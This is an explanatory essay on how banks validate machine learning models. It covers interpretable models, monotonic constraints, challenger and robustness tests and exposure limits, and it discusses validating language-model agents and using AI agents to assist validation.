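Suppose, in another invented example, that a new model stops 80% of attempted fraud of a familiar kind but only 10% of a new kind. Each week, a tenth of the fraudsters still using the old method switch to the new one. After seven weeks, the model stops about 43% of all attempted fraud, down from 80%. If victims take four weeks to complain, the bank's latest complete figures cover the third week, when the model was still stopping 61%. The bank can see that the model is getting worse, but it underestimates by how much. Under the six-month monitoring interval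 that the PRA criticised, the bank might not check these figures until much later.

Monitoring for drift, which compares a model's current inputs and scores with those from its training data, gives an earlier warning of some changes. It works well when customers in general start to behave differently, but it is less likely to detect a fraudster who has learned to resemble an ordinary customer, because the inputs look normal. Samtani reports that HSBC uses drift metrics to decide when to retrain its money-laundering model, and that adding any new feature also requires retraining, which is expensive and slow.

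Pressure to respond quickly leaves validators less time. The HKMA describes a digital bank that began testing a system in June 2025 to find suspicious faces and backgrounds in customers' identity photographs, and put the first version into production within three months. Early accuracy was 65% to 70%, but it improved after staff labelled the suspicious part of each image. The bank reports that it now detects 30% more mule accounts and that its transaction-monitoring alerts have fallen by 25%, largely because it stops criminals before they open an account.

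That explanation is plausible, but a validator should not accept it on the alert count alone. Alerts would also fall if some transaction data went missing, or if mules had learned to avoid the monitoring system. The bank can't find the answer by studying the customers it turned away, because they never had accounts to misuse. It could test its explanation by comparing the number of its accounts that police link to fraud before and after the change. If that number has fallen too, criminals are probably going elsewhere.

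The Federal Reserve and its partners accept that a bank with an urgent business need may have to use a model before validation is complete, provided that it considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This can be a reasonable risk for a fraud model, because victims' complaints will expose a bad one within weeks, but a bank may never get such a warning about a money-laundering model.

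## How validators work when they cannot see inside a model

A validator has to recommend approving a model, restricting it or sending it back, even when outcomes arrive late and explanation charts may mislead. The fullest account of how bank validators do this is *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024). When it came out, Aijun Zhang worked at the US bank Wells Fargo. Agus Sudjianto had also worked there, in model risk, and had since joined H2O.ai, which sells machine learning software. Sudjianto and Zhang describe many methods but don't report how many faults each has found, so readers have to judge the methods by how they work.

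### Models that a reviewer can read

Sudjianto and Zhang treat SHAP and LIME as approximations that may not explain a model accurately. They favour models that a validator can read directly. One such type has the form

$$f(x) = g_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $g_0$ is a constant, each $g_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $g_{jk}$ is a surface for what two features add in combination. The formula includes no combinations of three or more features, so every effect in the model can be plotted.

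Gradient boosting produces a model of this form if the developer keeps the trees shallow. A tree with a single test uses one feature, so even hundreds of trees that test income add up to one income curve. If the trees are two tests deep, each path uses at most two features, and the model breaks down into curves for single features and surfaces for pairs. A model with 12 features then has 12 curves and at most 66 surfaces. If higher income raises the predicted risk only for people new to their job, that reversal will appear on the surface for income and job tenure.

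The validator does need to know whether the model's effects have been "purified", which means that whatever one feature can account for alone has been moved out of the surfaces and into that feature's curve. Without this convention, a developer could move part of the income curve onto the income-and-tenure surface without changing anybody's score, so the income curve could look flat in a model that relies heavily on income. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-access software package whose two-test trees have purified effects.

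A model can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is readable. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) warns that rule lists, trees and additive models become harder to follow as they grow, and a model with 100 features has 4,950 possible two-feature interactions. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore recommend penalising complexity during training so that only a few interactions remain. They also count some neural networks as locally interpretable, because these networks divide customers into regions and apply one linear equation in each. A validator can read the exact equation for any applicant, but there may be thousands of regions, so this is more useful for investigating one rejection than for judging the model as a whole.

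### The price in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody knows which cases those are. This argument works best against LIME, which builds a simple stand-in for the model. It is weaker against SHAP, which doesn't try to reproduce the model. Rudin would prefer to call that kind of output a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

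Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. On a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the data and correcting them. A bank could gain in the same way if the people reading the curves recognise errors, but participants in the planted-fault experiments often failed to do so.

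Evidence from credit data seems to contradict her. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which models that combine many smaller ones consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, so a gain of 4 points might raise a lender's AUC from 75% to 79%. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites earlier work by Alonso and Carbó, who estimated that machine learning's greater predictive power could reduce a bank's capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%, a reduction that a large bank would be reluctant to give up.

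But a benchmark of this kind measures the gain over traditional methods such as logistic regression, and a bank today could also choose a shallow boosted model, which is still readable. The shallow model would keep most of the 3 to 5 points if they come from nonlinear effects of single features, but not if they come from combinations of four or five features. Developers can find out how much a particular portfolio would lose by training both the shallow model and the more complex one, and validators can ask to see the result.

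One compromise is a hybrid model, which adds a nonlinear part to an interpretable baseline so that a validator can measure how much of each score comes from the part that is hard to read. Another is to train a black box on all the features, use explanation tools to pick the most important ones, and fit a readable model to those. This produces a smaller model to review, but its features are chosen using the tools' unreliable rankings.

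### A rule about missed payments

A monotonic constraint is a smaller concession than a fully readable model. It is a software setting that stops predicted risk from falling as a feature rises. Suppose the data on missed payments contain an odd result.

| Missed payments | Borrowers | Defaults | Observed default rate | Closest prediction that never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 2% |
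| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 500 | 45 | 9% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 40 | 6 | 15% | 15% |

An unconstrained model may predict that borrowers with three missed payments are safer than those with two. The constraint forbids this, so the model fits best by giving both groups their combined default rate, 51 defaults among 600 borrowers. Boosting software gets a similar result by rejecting any split in a tree that would lower the predicted risk as missed payments increase.

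The dip could easily be chance. If the true rate for three missed payments were 9%, a group of 100 borrowers would have six or fewer defaults about one time in five. The dip could also be real but misleading, perhaps because the bank lent to people with three missed payments only after an underwriter had met them, and those borrowers were unusually reliable. The constraint would then slightly overstate their risk, but it would protect the bank when the model scored applicants no underwriter had met.

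The guarantee holds only while all other features stay the same. If the model also contains "missed payments in the last year" and the developer constrained only the lifetime count, the model could still learn a perverse effect from the unconstrained feature. A validator therefore has to check whether the setting is on and which features it constrains. The validator must also know enough about lending to recognise features, such as age, for which no single direction is right.

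Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy models lose under monotonicity constraints. He trained boosted models with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries and the same training and test data for each pair of models. The relative reduction in AUC ranged from almost zero to 2.9%. It was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and around 2% to 3% on smaller ones with many constrained features.

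These losses look small compared with the gain from using machine learning at all, but the study's design slightly understates them. Koklev left a feature unconstrained when the evidence about its direction was ambiguous or mixed, so the constraints seldom conflicted with the data. The two largest datasets also had the fewest features, eight and ten, so the results can't show whether the losses would be as small in a large portfolio with 300 features.

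Koklev also trained models with constraints deliberately set in the wrong direction, and validators could do the same. If reversing a constraint barely reduces accuracy, the data contain little evidence about the direction, and the constraint depends on the developer's economic reasoning.

### A second model with the same mistake

Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing a model with a simpler challenger, to check whether the model's complexity is justified, and with a more complex one, to check whether the model misses patterns in the data. If a boosted challenger beats a scorecard by 4 points of AUC, the validator can look for the interactions that the scorecard left out. According to Risk.net's *Banks tout machine learning amid regulatory concerns*, banks have used machine learning to build challengers even while regulators were sceptical of black boxes.

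The validator has to be good at building models, because a carelessly built challenger makes the developer's model look excellent. Even a good one can't detect every kind of error. Write each model's prediction as the true risk $p$, plus an error $b$ that comes from the shared data, plus an error $e$ of its own:

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 = (p + b + e_1) - (p + b + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

The shared error cancels, so the comparison can't reveal it however large it is.

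Suppose 200 out of 1,000 struggling borrowers could not repay, but the bank refinanced 80 of them and recorded the old loans as repaid, so the data show only 120 defaults. A scorecard and a boosted model trained on these data will both predict a default rate of about 12% for such borrowers, when the true rate is 20%. Testing the models on held-back loans will not reveal the problem, because those loans have the same recording error. The validator would do better to check a sample of loan files by hand, or to compare the model with a credit bureau's score built from other lenders' records.

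Challenger models expose errors that come from the algorithm. McKinsey's *Derisking machine learning and artificial intelligence* describes a bank that used a random forest to detect money laundering. Random forests tend to favour features with many distinct values, so the model relied on features with many categories, such as occupation, although features with fewer, such as country, were better predictors. McKinsey suggests using challengers with different algorithms for this kind of problem.

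In another of McKinsey's cases, an institution used software that automatically generates and tests large numbers of features. The software picked out meaningless sequences of letters in applications as predictors of fraud, because it searched for whatever scored best on held-back data. A challenger model built with the same software on the same applications might have found the same sequences, but a person who read the list of features would have questioned them.

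### Looking for weak spots

A model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong for a particular group. Validators can look for such groups with the WeakSpot test in PiML. They run the model on customers held back from training, record each error, sort the customers into bands of a single feature, such as income, and look for bands with large errors. They then do the same for combinations of two features, such as low income with a high loan-to-value ratio. A second test compares errors on the training and held-back data within each slice to find groups where the model has memorised its training examples.

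These tests need only the features, the predictions and the outcomes. Sudjianto and colleagues note that the software can work from a list of prediction scores without the model, so a bank could use it to test a vendor's credit score. This reduces the access problem, although the bank still couldn't find out why the vendor's model failed for a group. The tests are little use for detecting money laundering, because the bank has no outcomes from which to calculate errors.

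The search takes little skill to run but more to interpret. With 100 features in ten bands each, there are 1,000 single slices and 495,000 combinations of two. If the search flagged 1% of the combinations by chance, the validator would have nearly 5,000 false leads. Retesting on a second set of loans would eliminate most of them, and someone who knows the business could rank the rest. The search also misses faults that only appear when three features combine, and faults in groups that the data don't identify, such as customers who applied through a particular broker.

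Sudjianto and Zhang also recommend clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar customers without being told which features matter. A cluster can involve many features at once, but it is harder to describe than a slice. A validator who reports that the model performs badly on "cluster 7" must work out who is in it before anyone can fix the model.

### Changing the inputs on purpose

In another set of tests, validators alter the customers' data and record how the model responds. In PiML's robustness test, the validator adds small random errors to features such as income, measures accuracy again, and repeats this with larger errors. Suppose one model's AUC falls from 80% to 74% and another's from 79% to 78%. Many validators would prefer the second, because the first probably depends on fine details that won't recur. Sudjianto and Zhang call this benign overfitting, meaning the model has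 fitted noise but still does well on historical test data.

An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the formatting of an application, and checks that the score stays the same. A validator can also test a rule, such as that an extra missed payment should never lower a customer's predicted risk. The validator adds one missed payment to each of 10,000 customers' records and counts how often the predicted risk falls. The count should be zero if the model was built with that rule as a constraint. The test provides evidence about whether a vendor's model has the constraint when the bank can't look this up, as long as the contract permits the queries.

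Random changes to a model's inputs can create customers who could not exist, as explanation tools do, and a poor score for them may not matter. Matkovska, who directs model validation at First Citizens Bank in the United States, also finds in *Challenges in Validating Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Models* that standard sensitivity tests are hard to interpret when the model is complex. She points out that calculating a prediction error is fairly easy, but finding the reason for it is not.

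Some tests measure how far to trust individual predictions. In split conformal prediction, the validator sets aside some cases that the model never saw and records how wrong each prediction was. If 90% of forecasts of the loss on a defaulted loan were within £400 of the truth, the bank puts a range of £400 on either side of each new forecast. About 90% of the ranges will contain the true loss, whatever type of model made the forecasts. (The exact calculation includes a small adjustment for the size of the sample.)

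The guarantee is attractive because it requires no understanding of the model, but it holds only on average, and only if new loans resemble the old ones. Ranges could be right for 95% of ordinary borrowers and 45% of the self-employed, and the overall figure would still be 90% if the self-employed made up a tenth of the loans. A validator who knows this will calculate coverage separately for important groups.

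### What testing can replace

Some bankers at the Bank of England's roundtables wanted to rely less on understanding a model's inner workings and more on testing what it does. The advantage of testing is that it works on any model, including purchased models and those no expert could explain, and it directly checks whether the predictions are right, which is what the bank cares about.

Testing a model is difficult because someone has to think of each test. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes ordinary validation, which measures average accuracy, from stress testing, which examines extreme conditions that haven't occurred recently. A validator can estimate average accuracy from a random sample of past customers, but has no such sample of future conditions and must invent them. The tests therefore don't show how the model would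 perform under conditions that nobody thought of.

Even under familiar conditions, passing a few tests is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. That limit is about 22% after 12 passed tests, and it takes 299 to bring it down to 1%. Tests that are variations on one scenario aren't independent and count for less.

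Understanding a model helps people decide what to test. In the apartment-price experiments, the researchers used their model's coefficients to find its weakness. Understanding a model and testing its behaviour are therefore less opposed than the roundtable discussion suggested. Sudjianto and colleagues' software is largely a collection of behavioural tests, but they packaged it with interpretable models and recommend using both.

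When a bank uses a large language model to answer customers' letters, validators may only be able to test it, because no model they could read can do the task. For credit decisions, the bank can choose a shallow or constrained model that validators can read.

### Limits on use

If validators can't settle their doubts about a model, they can recommend limiting the damage it could do. The crudest way is to avoid using machine learning for important decisions. McKinsey reports that many banks restricted it to low-risk uses such as digital marketing, and that one bank barred its human resources department from using a machine learning tool to screen résumés. McKinsey considers better validation the only sustainable course, though it had a validation business to promote.

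An exposure limit is more precise. Suppose the bank lets a new model approve no more than £20 million of loans in its first year. If the model is useless, a quarter of the loans default and the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the bank loses £3 million. The validator can calculate this without knowing how the model works. The limit protects the bank's money but does not protect applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

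The bank can also send some decisions to a person. McKinsey suggests preset values that trigger a manual review. One way to choose them is to use the ranges from conformal prediction, because a wide range marks an uncertain prediction. This works only if the reviewer does better than the model on those cases. In the larger of the two fraud experiments, analysts who had the model's score caught only about half of the fraud in a set of payments that were mostly uncertain cases. A validator should also test the reviewers by comparing their decisions with later outcomes. Reviewers may also ignore the model. At one bank, relationship managers disregarded a system's sales recommendations because they couldn't explain them.

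A fallback model, usually the old scorecard, lets the bank switch off the new one, but validators then have to validate both. A scorecard that nobody has checked for three years may be worse than the faulty model it replaces, and if both depend on the same data feed, a broken feed will disable both.

All these restrictions depend on the bank knowing which models it has and how risky they are. McKinsey describes a model risk team that was certain its bank had no machine learning models until it found that the innovation department had been developing them for fraud and cybersecurity. Prorokowski, in *Model risk quantification for machine learning models in credit risk*, found that every participating bank had trouble building an effective tool for rating model risk. They had the same trouble with conventional credit models, so machine learning is not the only cause.

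### Validating generative models

These methods are even harder to apply to language models. Risk.net's *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance* points out that validators have long assumed that the same input produces the same output, and have tested outputs against an assumed mathematical truth. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and more than one may be acceptable.

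*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) applies the traditional parts of validation to generative AI. The review of conceptual soundness also covers the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, because changing it changes the system's behaviour. Outcomes analysis includes tests for factual errors and for answers that are accurate but break the bank's standards of acceptable language. Somebody has to judge those answers, so the validator must also check whether two judges agree.

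Agents, which use other software to carry out tasks, are even harder to validate. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that an agent may take different actions after identical prompts, and that it can write to databases, execute trades and call on other agents. The paper argues that point-in-time validation and occasionally updated inventories no longer suit such systems. US supervisors have left agents out of their model risk guidance, so banks must design their own controls.

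One of the more useful ways to validate an agent is to look inside the system without trying to understand the language model. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) calls testing from the outside "necessary but insufficient" and recommends replaying a task with one part changed. For example, if an assistant quotes the wrong fee for repaying a mortgage early, the validator reruns the question, supplying the correct fee document by hand. If the answer is now right, the document search was probably at fault. If it is still wrong, the fault is probably in the language model or its instructions, which requires a different remedy.

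Replay requires records of each step and the ability to change the parts, which a bank may not have for a vendor's product. It also requires software engineering skills that few people would have learned by reviewing scorecards. *Belief at Risk* (2026) describes a method that requires still more expertise. A language model turns evidence into probabilities for several hidden states, such as calm or troubled markets, and a statistical filter keeps those probabilities consistent over time. A validator can then audit the system's recorded probabilities separately from the losses its actions cause. This may give validators a method they lack, but only if they know Bayesian filtering and control theory.

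Sudjianto has also written about these systems. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) cites his paper with Lukasz Szpruch and others on governing financial agents while they run.

### Language models as validators

Banks are also considering whether AI could do some of the validation. In *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article on Risk.net, Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK, describes software that gathers information about a model and drafts a first report listing the data to examine and the tests to run. She says this gives validators more time to challenge assumptions. In the same discussion, an associate partner at McKinsey says many banks report finishing validations 20% to 30% faster.

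That figure measures the speed of conventional automation, which follows fixed steps, not how many faults it finds. On AI, Ancira says only that Santander UK is starting to think about how to use it and how validators could become confident in its output. She also warns against using exactly the same tools in the first and second lines. The reason follows from the algebra of challenger models. If the same language model helps write the developer's documents and then checks them, any misconception it has will be in both the documents and the check, so the check won't reveal it.

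*Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two groups of AI agents built at the US lender Discover. The first group used public data to develop models for credit card fraud, card approvals and loan defaults. The second checked the documents against the company's modelling guide, retrained the model to see whether the results matched, assessed conceptual soundness and ran extra tests that a human expert requested.

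On the loan data, the second group of agents found that accuracy fell to 79.1% when the inputs shifted, and Okpala and colleagues conclude that the model may be susceptible to such changes. The test was useful, but somebody still had to work out what the result meant for the bank. From the reported figures, a validator could infer that about 22% of the borrowers defaulted, so a lender that approved everybody would have been right 78% of the time. The validator could also infer that the model still caught about 72% of defaulters, but that nearly half the people it flagged would have repaid.

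Okpala and colleagues checked every output and the code by hand and found the results consistent and accurate. This is reassuring about the calculations, but they planted no faults, so their work can't show whether the agents would find an error in a developer's model. If a validator must check every line an agent produces, the agent saves less time than it appears to, and the validator needs at least as much skill as before.

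Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, proposes a fairer test that credits an agent only with faults the bank's ordinary automated tests miss. He made six versions of an artificial scorecard containing five faults, and the ordinary tests reported three of them. One of the other two was a developer's claim that predictions were acceptable, although one segment had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. He then scored five scripted reviewers, which were simple programs, not language models.

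| Scripted reviewer | All faults found | Faults found beyond the ordinary tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | none |
| Repeats the test results | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | adds nothing |
| Escalates everything | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms out of 14 |
| Believes the developer | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | accepts all 3 false statements |

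By the usual count, each of the four flawed reviewers finds 60% of the faults, all of which the bank already knew about. They are therefore equally good on that measure, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 60% figure.

Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet evaluated a real agent, and his experience shows how hard that will be. Three earlier versions of his test passed all their own checks (15, 41 and 62, respectively) but contained nine defects in total. In one version, the wording of the records hinted at the answers. In another, the software never ran the model it was supposed to check. AI-assisted reviews found all nine defects, which is modest evidence that language models can help an expert find faults in a test.

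Risk.net's *Bot’s job?* reports that some quants doubt that AI can validate models, while supervisors cautiously welcome it. Neither the Discover experiment nor the Santander account measures whether validators find more faults with AI than without it. For now, the tools seem likely to narrow the skills gap in routine work, such as comparing documents with a standard, but open another, because validators must also learn to judge an agent's review.

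An agent could also lead to better ordinary tests, which the bank would keep even if it stopped using the agent. When an agent finds a fault that a fixed check could have caught, Ahmadi Achachlouei adds that check to the ordinary tests, and validators can read exactly what it does. He did this for the segment that had 45 defaults, which the ordinary tests now report without an agent.

His last condition is that an agent must pay for itself once the bank counts the time people spend checking it. With fixed costs of $100,000, other costs of $100 per review and staff at $150 an hour, an agent has to save more than 14 hours per review if the bank does 50 such reviews, and more than 67 if it does only ten.
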